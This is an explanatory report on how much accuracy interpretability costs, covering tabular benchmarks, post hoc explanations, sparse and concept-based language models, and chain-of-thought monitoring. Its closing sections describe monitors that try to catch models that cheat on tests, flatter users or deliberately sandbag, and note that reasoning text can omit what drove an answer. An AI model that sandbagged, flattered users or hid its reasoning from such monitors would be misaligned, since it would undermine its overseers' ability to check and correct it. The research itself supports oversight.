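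*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes/no outcomes. It includes no opaque model for comparison, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by insisting on interpretability. The best interpretable method depended heavily on the task. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, usually performed best, and a dataset's characteristics helped to predict the best method. For yes/no outcomes, the researchers found no stable ranking and could not reliably predict the best method, so a lender predicting default would have to try several.

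Obster studied how interpretability relates to predictive performance, using bicycle traffic data from four cities. Among models that were interpretable by design, the more interpretable ones tended to predict less well. This is evidence of a trade-off, but only among interpretable models and in one kind of data. It is consistent with the errors above, where the plainest model did worst on bicycle rentals and a more flexible interpretable model recovered most of the loss. It does not show that moving from there to an opaque model improves predictions as much.

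### Tabular foundation models

Since 2022, researchers have developed a different kind of opaque model for tables, called a tabular foundation model. It is a large neural network that its developers train once, usually on artificial datasets, and then apply to new tables without further training. To create an artificial dataset, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates values from it and chooses one column as the outcome. After training on many such tables, the model can use a lender's past loans and a new application to predict how the new loan will turn out, in a single pass.

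No part of this network corresponds to a curve for income. Its prediction depends on all the past loans in its input as well as the new application, so an explanation has to account for both. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found that models with different designs reach their answers by fairly simple comparisons of similarity, which may eventually give researchers a way to explain them.

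The best evidence on how these models compare with interpretable ones comes from *TabArena*, a public benchmark (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research by hand and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, tables with fewer than 500 training cases, and data that leaked the answer or did not represent a real prediction task. The car-price data above, with 205 cases, would have been too small. For most models, they tried 200 random combinations of settings in addition to the default.

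TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, which predicts how often one model will beat another. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. TabArena also measures each model's room for improvement, which is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces the model's error, averaged over the datasets. A value of 20% means that, on average, the best method has an error of 80 where the model has an error of 100.

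Cheng and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The following figures are for the strongest version of each model:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted decision trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | averaged decision trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
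| Linear model | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and LimiX-2 should beat it on about 98%. On average, the EBM is ahead of the random forest and only about four points behind CatBoost, which was among the strongest opaque methods before foundation models appeared. Rudin's 2018 claim therefore still looks reasonable for the opaque models she had in mind. But the EBM is seventeen points behind LimiX-2, a newer foundation model. CatBoost is itself thirteen points behind LimiX-2, so most of the EBM's gap reflects the advantage of foundation models over nearly everything else.

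The loss from using an additive model also depends on the task. On the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, the average gap was 16.4% for the EBM and 10.2% for CatBoost, a difference of about six points. On the other 38 datasets, where models predict categories, the overall averages imply gaps of about 22% for the EBM and 19% for CatBoost, a difference of only three points. The smaller difference is more relevant to a lender predicting whether borrowers will repay.

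These figures may overstate the gap in practice. They compare each model with the best of 99 entries on each dataset, and nobody knows before testing which entry that will be. Even the leading model falls short of this standard, and every strong new entry widens the gap for all the others. The company that employs Cheng and colleagues has its own model in eleventh place on the leaderboard, although that gives it no obvious reason to favour either LimiX-2 or the EBM. The EBM in the table combines many EBMs with different settings, and a person would have to read all their curves together. A single EBM with default settings had a gap of 22.2%, so using one instead reduces accuracy relatively little.

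TabArena also draws its test cases at random from the same population as its training cases, whereas a lender trains on past borrowers and scores future ones. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data. The BeyondArena rankings that Cheng and colleagues reproduce include no additive model, but they suggest that the foundation models' lead may shrink in such tests. On classification, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular was about 13 points ahead of CatBoost in TabArena and 11 in BeyondArena. On numerical outcomes, its lead was about nine points in TabArena and six in BeyondArena. The two benchmarks use different datasets and compare different sets of models, so the change of test period may not be the only reason for the smaller leads.

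### Whether people find simple models easier to understand

All these comparisons sort models by their mathematical form. Zschech and colleagues state that by interpretability they mean what a model can display, not how users perceive it. Their EBM for loan repayment used 23 variables and could include ten heat maps of pairs of variables. Each plot is easy to read, but to check one decision, a loan officer has to look up a value on every plot and add up the values.

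Researchers in Magdeburg and Würzburg instead asked users how explainable they found the algorithms. According to OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the university in Magdeburg, the algorithms fell into three groups rather than the smooth sequence that DARPA drew. Users found decision trees and similar models most explainable. They did not always find a model explainable when it was interpretable in theory, and the results also varied with the data. On more complex datasets, the algorithms differed more in accuracy and less in explainability.

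If that result holds generally, a lender with a complicated problem could give up a good deal of accuracy for a model that its staff find hardly any clearer. The result also weakens the common assumption that a linear model must be easier to understand than an opaque one with a good explanation. But the study measured how explainable the models seemed to people, and someone can find a model clear and still misunderstand it. Needs also differ between users, since an auditor who has to verify a model's workings can use the exact curves of an additive model even if a customer would find them tedious.

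### Keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterwards

A lender that wants the accuracy of an opaque model can leave it unchanged and add a post hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP are two especially common methods. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs for similar cases. SHAP treats the inputs as players on a team and divides credit for the prediction among them, using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings. With either method, the explanation may be wrong about the model.

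Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model unavoidably contain some error. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and a lender could make decisions with the explanation alone. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are. If a lender used such explanations in 10,000 refusal letters, about 1,000 applicants could receive an account that doesn't match what the model did.

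This argument applies most directly to explanations of the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be much shorter than the model and still be faithful in Doshi-Velez and Kortz's sense, which applies only to that applicant and similar ones.

Suppose a bank's opaque model approves people whose income is at least three times their debts. It refuses a woman with an income of $41,000 and debts of $15,000. A post hoc method produces the explanation that the model refuses people who earn less than $45,000, which is correct for anyone with her debts. An auditor then tests the explanation on altered versions of her application. If he varies her income by up to $4,000 and her debts by up to $1,000 in either direction, drawing values uniformly from those ranges, the explanation agrees with the model about 91% of the time. If he varies them by up to $12,000 and $3,000, agreement falls to 81%.

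An auditor can therefore measure faithfulness, but the result depends on how far from the original case they test. A good score also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. This one would lead the woman to think she needs to earn another $4,000 a year, when paying off $1,400 of her debts would have been enough.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS, found that race was a factor in the linear model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. That correlation means an explanation based on race could predict many of COMPAS's scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead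 of explanations.

Testing on real defendants may not reveal this mistake, because race and criminal history are correlated in the data. Changing only a defendant's race can reveal it, because the explanation's output changes while the output of a model that ignores race stays the same. But the investigator has to be able to query the model, and the owner of a proprietary system may refuse. If she can query it, the test answers Rudin's objection for race, though she would have to repeat it for every other factor the explanation mentions.

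An explanation may correctly identify which inputs mattered but leave out how the model used them. Rudin shows two maps of the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a neural network to its answer, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Similarly, a refusal letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how the model used it.

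The evidence on how well common explanation methods perform is less settled than either side suggests. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have assessed the faithfulness of methods such as LIME, but that no accepted measure can show which of two similar methods is better. They also warn that slight, deliberate changes to an input can produce a misleading explanation. Calculating exact SHAP values can be computationally intractable, even for logistic regression, and the available software is slow on large datasets. A lender can check agreement on its own cases, but it has no general guarantee when choosing a method.

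Developers can make an opaque model easier to explain by limiting its complexity. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas describe a way to tune a model for accuracy while reducing how many variables it uses, how many interact with each other, and how many have an effect that changes direction. The procedure produces a range of models that balance these aims differently. For example, a lender could choose one with eight variables and two interactions, in which a higher income never lowers the score. This model would still need a post hoc explanation, but there would be far fewer effects to describe, and auditors could test each one separately.

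## Language models built to be interpretable

People can read an additive model because each column of the table has a meaning and gets its own curve. A language model's input is only a string of tokens. Facts about the text that matter for the next word, such as whether a quotation is still open or whether the subject is an election, appear only in the activations the network computes. To make such a model interpretable, a developer has to give those activations a meaning or find one in them. Barbiero's claim that interpretable language models can match opaque ones depends on how much this reduces performance.

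OpenAI has trained models with very few connections so that people can trace the connections. Guide Labs has trained a model to make its predictions through labelled concepts. Other researchers leave the model as it is and train a second network to translate its activations. A model's reasoning text is easier to read than any of these, but ordinary training does not ensure that the text matches the model's computation.

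### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and neurons compute new numbers from a single token's list. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost no weight is zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every number in the list.

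A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Two neurons could represent three concepts this way, with cats as (1, 0), contract law as (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking as (−0.5, −0.87). This works well as long as text is seldom about two of these concepts at once. A passage about both law and cooking would produce (−1, 0), the opposite of cats. But even when a passage is about only one of them, a researcher who looks only at the first neuron can't tell law from cooking, because its value is −0.5 for both.

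### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this tangle by allowing each neuron only a few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of positions, so training tends to put each concept in one place.

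The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the parts of the model that perform each one. They attached a switch to every neuron and to every other point where a layer reads or writes a number. Switching a part off froze it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responded to the input. For each task, an optimizer adjusted the switches to keep both the errors and the number of active parts low. The parts left on and the nonzero weights connecting them formed the circuit for that task.

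They measured errors by the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct token more probability. The search usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which a model reaches if it gives the right answer a probability of 86% every time. Performance on a task was preserved when they froze everything outside its circuit, but severely damaged when they froze only the circuit. They also compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

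One of these circuits closes strings. A Python programmer can write `print("hello")` or `print('hello')`, but the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. The model receives the text up to the end of "hello" and has to choose the mark. Its circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the earliest layer is positive for either kind of mark. It acts as a detector.
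2. Another neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. It acts as a classifier.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for an earlier token where the detector is on, and so finds the opening mark.
4. The head copies the classifier's value from that token to the current one. A positive value makes the double mark more likely, and a negative value makes the single mark more likely.

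The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its parts also respond to things other than quotation marks in ordinary code, so the description fully covers how the circuit does this task but not everything its parts do in the model.

Understanding a circuit can reveal mistakes that nobody has observed. One of the models determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

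### What sparse models cost

Such explanations take a lot of work. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a researcher-day on each. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. If a dense model cost $10,000 to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

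In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger can improve both. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and 1 million nonzero weights, an average of 100 per neuron. If the developers widen it to 40,000 neurons but still allow only 1 million nonzero weights, the average falls to 25, and each neuron's connections are easier to trace. The wider model can express everything the narrower one could, and many more arrangements of its weights are possible. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, the class of permitted models has grown, so its approximation error can't rise.

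Gao and colleagues still think it infeasible to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) this way. The main obstacle is hardware, because the chips that train language models are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units combined. A few nonzero weights scattered among zeros don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use its slower units. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic.

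Training is also wasteful, because the program has to calculate updates for all the weights, including those currently at zero, to choose which to keep. The researchers think better software could reduce this waste, but they do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones. They have also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A more capable model might need enormous circuits for complicated behaviour, or work in ways that have no simple description.

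### Whether single weights have a meaning

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could identify everywhere a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places. Each description was a small computer program, for example one that looks for verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

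To test a description, the researchers left the weight at zero everywhere in the text except where the description applied. This had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance, and using the weight only where the description did not apply had to restore no more than 25%. The description also had to exclude at least half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would restore all the performance without explaining anything. The researchers then repeated the test on text they had not used to write or choose the description. The last column of the table counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples.

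| Model | Type | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Short-story model | sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Short-story model | dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, since a weight of zero has no effect to explain. The fairest comparison is between the two short-story models, because they have the same architecture. The share of weights with a reliable description was about six times higher in the sparse one. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights tested in the best model had no reliable short description. Successful descriptions also explain only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

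The method replaces the researcher's day of work with computation. A model with 50,000 nonzero weights would need up to 5 million candidate descriptions, and a program would have to rerun the model to test each one. This may be practical for a small model, but a frontier model has far more weights, and the study's results for dense models suggest that few of those weights would have a reliable description.

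### Routing predictions through labelled concepts

Guide Labs chose a set of concepts before training Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, and built the model around them. The company announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in August. The figures for the model's performance and interpretability are the developer's own. Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

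Steerling-8B extends concept bottleneck models, which predict from features people can name. No list of concepts could cover everything that matters in language, so Steerling-8B also has unlabeled channels, as sidechannel models for photographs do.

To create the labels, Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. It then trained a smaller network, built on a model with 0.6 billion weights, to recognise these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, the labelling would have taken a little over 2% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. This estimate excludes the work of creating the list of concepts.

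The concept layer comes just before the model chooses a token. At this point an ordinary transformer has a list of numbers, h, which it uses to score every possible token. Steerling-8B divides the list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the labelled concepts. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, and a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The layer multiplies each list by its concept's strength and adds up the results. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is the rest of h.

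The model calculates a token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the score divides into the same parts as h. Suppose the word "ballot" has a score of 7.0 in some sentence. The concept "state elections" would add 4.0 at full strength, but its strength here is 0.9, so it adds 3.6. Other labelled concepts add 0.9, unlabelled ones 1.9 and the residual 0.6. A reader can see that "state elections" accounts for about half the score, which would be 3.4 without it.

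Several training measures encourage the model to use the concepts. Training penalises the model when the layer misses a labelled concept, when the residual is large, or when labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap. Early in training, the program often replaces the model's concept predictions with the correct labels. It also removes the residual at random, so the model can't depend on it. In the later stages, the layer uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token.

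### How much performance the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer raises a model's loss, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using the same data and training procedure. They tested both left-to-right and blank-filling models, over a thousandfold range of computation. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a summary published in June 2026, describes the result as a small gap in loss that stays constant with scale.

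The fitted curves assume that the loss falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computation and a higher value of a means faster improvement. For left-to-right models, a was 0.060 without the concept layer and 0.070 with it. For blank-filling models, it was 0.053 without the layer and 0.072 with it. Multiplying the computation by 1,000 would reduce the ratio of the interpretable models' loss to the opaque models' loss by about 7% for left-to-right models and 12% for blank-filling ones. If these trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually become better than the opaque ones.

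Madsen and colleagues do not expect the faster improvement to last. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the smallest models but only 4% of Steerling-8B. That large share makes the smallest interpretable models unusually weak, so the larger ones look better by comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the loss of performance did not grow over the range tested, but weaker evidence that it stays constant in large models, because the largest run in the experiment used only about a thousandth of Steerling-8B's computation.

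The researchers also used the small models to predict that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61. Its actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than predicted. The small models were interpretable too, so the prediction can't show how well an opaque model would have done.

Madsen and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of the full-sized model, Steerling-8B, with those of other organisations' models, which were trained on different data and with more computation. The comparison does not include an opaque model trained on the same data and with the same computation as Steerling-8B. The table gives the average score on all seven tests and an average, calculated from the same results, for the five that do not test mathematics.

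| Model | Training computation | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the other models' average and ahead of those trained with comparable computation. The first claim is roughly right, since the other six models average 57.8. The second does not fit LLaDA 8B, which fills in blanks as Steerling-8B does and scored ten points higher with about twice the computation. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of mathematics. It scored 44.4 on school-level word problems, against 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek.

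That advantage probably has little to do with the concept layer. Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on the same problems before a late stage of training that included more mathematics. A change in training data can move a score by 30 points, which is enough to hide whether the layer helps or hurts. The testing procedures may also differ, because most of the other models' scores come from their own developers' reports.

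The gap is wider among versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 and five other models averaged 45.4. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from the concept layer and how much from the other models' extra computation and different data. Training an otherwise identical model without the concept layer would settle the question, but it would take nearly as much computation as Steerling-8B's main training run, which used about 161,000 GPU-hours.

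### Whether the labelled concepts drive the output

Dividing a score exactly among concepts does not show that the concepts produced it. The residual is by definition whatever the concepts leave out, so the parts would add up to the right total even if the labels were meaningless. The division is informative only if the residual is small and the labels are accurate.

Guide Labs reported in February that more than 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concept layer, and Madsen and colleagues gave a figure of 87.6% in August. But this share includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones by three to one. The August formula also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. If the labelled concepts add 5 points, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept layer's share is 10 out of 11, or 91%, even though its contributions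 cancel out and the final score equals the residual.

A more direct test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model barely changed its scores on several benchmarks, which suggests that most of the useful information passes through the concepts. Separately, Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about a billion weights with no residual at all. It scored about 31% on a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The developers therefore kept the residual.

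The labels may also be incomplete. A concept labelled "sports" could also encode information about gender, because training reinforces any use of the concept that improves predictions. Researchers call this "concept leakage". An auditor would then see that "sports" had affected a hiring recommendation, but not that the concept was partly a proxy for gender. Using correct labels in early training makes leakage less likely, but by the end of training the model relies entirely on its own concept predictions.

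Guide Labs checked each concept's label against the words that the concept makes more likely. A language model rated the match at 3.77 out of 5 on average. This check can expose a plainly wrong label, but a "sports" concept could make all the expected words more likely and still carry hidden information about gender.

Madsen and colleagues also tried to change the model's writing by strengthening particular concepts. They tested 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model give each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The average concept score was 0.03 without any intervention, 0.91 when the researchers named the concept in the prompt, and 1.07 when they strengthened it. But strengthening the concept gave a quality score of only 0.97, compared with 1.59 for the prompt. The method also failed on roughly a third of the less common concepts,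 which never became active at any strength the researchers tried.

The developers responded by adding a short stage of training in which a program inserted concepts and rewarded the model for using the associated words. By the end of the late training, the scores had risen to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This training makes the model easier to control, but it reveals less about why the model writes what it ordinarily does, because the developers trained it to respond to the intervention. They also inserted the concept in several earlier layers, but an explanation of a score refers only to the final concept layer.

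*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes an intervention closer to the explanation itself, replacing the strengths in Steerling-8B's concept layer with chosen values. According to its full title, methods of this kind "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". That conclusion covers more than one method, and the study also used an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper describes Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so the result may not be a reliable test of the concept layer.

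### Translating the activations of an unchanged model

Developers who don't want to change their model can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that makes the model's activations easier to interpret. It learns a large dictionary of features and represents each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One well-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The original model still produces the answers, so its users lose no accuracy.

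An autoencoder's reconstruction never matches the model's activations exactly. To measure the loss, researchers can run the model on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers have since developed autoencoders that reconstruct activations more accurately, so this figure may not apply to current methods.

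This loss affects users only if the developer runs the model on the reconstruction. Otherwise, it indicates how much of the computation the readable features miss. To guarantee that nothing outside the features influenced an answer, a developer would have to use the reconstruction and accept worse performance. Steerling-8B presents the same choice, since its residual also contains what the concepts fail to capture. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies in both cases, because the explanation may leave out what mattered to the answer.

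An autoencoder's features may also be less natural than their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues, whose company offers an alternative, cite research showing that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features. On some tests, random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones. Circuits built from such features can be large. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which explaining a behaviour took thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. To explain a past answer, a developer also needs the activations that produced it, which take up a lot of storage.

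Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with links that convert each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's classifier to indicate a single mark and converted this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code should end with a colon.

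This approach leaves the dense model in use, so only the people studying it need to train and run the sparse one. A sparse translation of everything a frontier model can do would still take too much computation. The researchers suggest training a sparse model on a narrow set of texts instead, such as those where a model might deceive its users.

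## The cost of keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is in ordinary words, so people can read it without sparse circuits or dictionaries of features. Suppose a lender uses such a model to review loan applications. A loan officer learns very little from the answer "refuse", but if the model counts the applicant's $15,000 debt twice in its reasoning text, the officer can see the mistake and correct the decision. Keeping the text readable can reduce accuracy, cost money or take time, depending on how the developer does it.

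### What reasoning text reveals

Reasoning text is informative because the model's later computation depends on it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing a token. A longer calculation has to continue in the text, where later tokens build on earlier ones. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that this training favours whatever text helps the model reach those answers.

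A model's written reasoning is not a full account of its computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows that fact can still follow the text. The researchers therefore measure monitorability instead of requiring completeness. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. It can be low because the text omits the relevant information or because the reader can't understand the text.

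*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also requires only that the text reveal the key factors behind an answer. It reports failures even when the model needs the reasoning text to reach the answer, so long, useful reasoning may still omit something that mattered. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend using reasoning text alongside other safety methods. They warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers' decisions could make the text less informative.

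### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI's study of December 2025 used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, or task settings. In each one, a monitor, usually another language model, reads what the evaluated model wrote and tries to predict something about its behaviour. The evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
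- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

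Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint, and a monitor shouldn't be expected to find the hint's influence in those cases. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 80% with one. The hint accounts for the increase of 60 percentage points, so at least 60/80 = 75% of the C answers given with the hint depended on it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the adjustment that divides the share of these answers the monitor flags by this 75% and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of them then scores 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

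Monitors that could read the reasoning text did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether the text shows that a model is adapting its answer to please the user. In two large training runs that rewarded correct answers, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs aren't enough to show what much more of this training would do.

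### The monitorability tax

If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, a developer can make a model more monitorable by using more computation. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models using amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then trained them all on the same problems in mathematics, science and programming, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, with capability measured as the average share of problems solved on three standard tests.

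A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations without writing it out.

The small model usually needs more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer with computation to spare could instead let the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one. OpenAI labels this trade on its chart as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

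This invented example shows where the extra computation comes from. It uses the estimate of two operations per weight per token and assumes that a monitor with 20 billion weights processes all the reasoning text.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 80 billion | 20 billion |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Operations to write the text | 160 trillion | 320 trillion |
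| Operations to read it | 40 trillion | 320 trillion |
| Total operations | 200 trillion | 640 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 150 |
| Time to write the text | 20 seconds | 53 seconds |

The small model needs a quarter as much computation per token, so writing the text takes more computation only if it produces more than four times as many tokens. Here it produces eight times as many, which doubles the computation for writing. Total computation more than triples because the monitor also has eight times as much to read. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the added delay. A lender might not mind an extra half-minute on a loan application, but a customer in a live chat probably would.

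The comparison has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, and a small model might do worse than a large one on unfamiliar tasks. The loss of capability would then be larger than the study suggests.

A developer can reduce the cost by asking for more reasoning only when a case needs a closer look. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, while keeping the original prompt, reasoning and answer available to them. This made four of its models easier to monitor on average, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. It helped less when the monitor saw the reply to the follow-up question without the new reasoning. These results are preliminary.

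Some developers train models to compress their reasoning, which saves tokens but can make the text harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that can reverse this. It rewards reasoning text that helps a reader predict the model's subsequent output. The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor, and it raised the monitorability of a model whose reasoning had been compressed. The developer runs this training once, whereas longer reasoning requires extra computation for every answer.

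### Correcting the scores for chance

Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's evaluations in April 2026, with a correction to how interventions are scored. For each problem, the evaluation collects 30 responses with an intervention, such as a hint, and 30 without it. Even when a hint has no effect, the target answer will by chance be more common with the hint than without it in about half of problems. The original method kept these problems, so a monitor could lose points for correctly finding no sign of the hint's influence.

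The new method randomly splits each group of responses, using 18 to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. The effect counts only if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance. If 5 of the 18 responses without a hint gave the target answer, at least 11 of the 18 with a hint would have to do so. The score is calculated from separate responses because a problem that passes by luck has an exaggerated effect in the responses used to test it, and that luck doesn't affect the others.

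The correction changed one of OpenAI's results on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, but Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. Many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the reasoning behind them contained no plan to fail that a monitor could detect. Under the new method, too few problems show a real effect after about step 600, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for that period.

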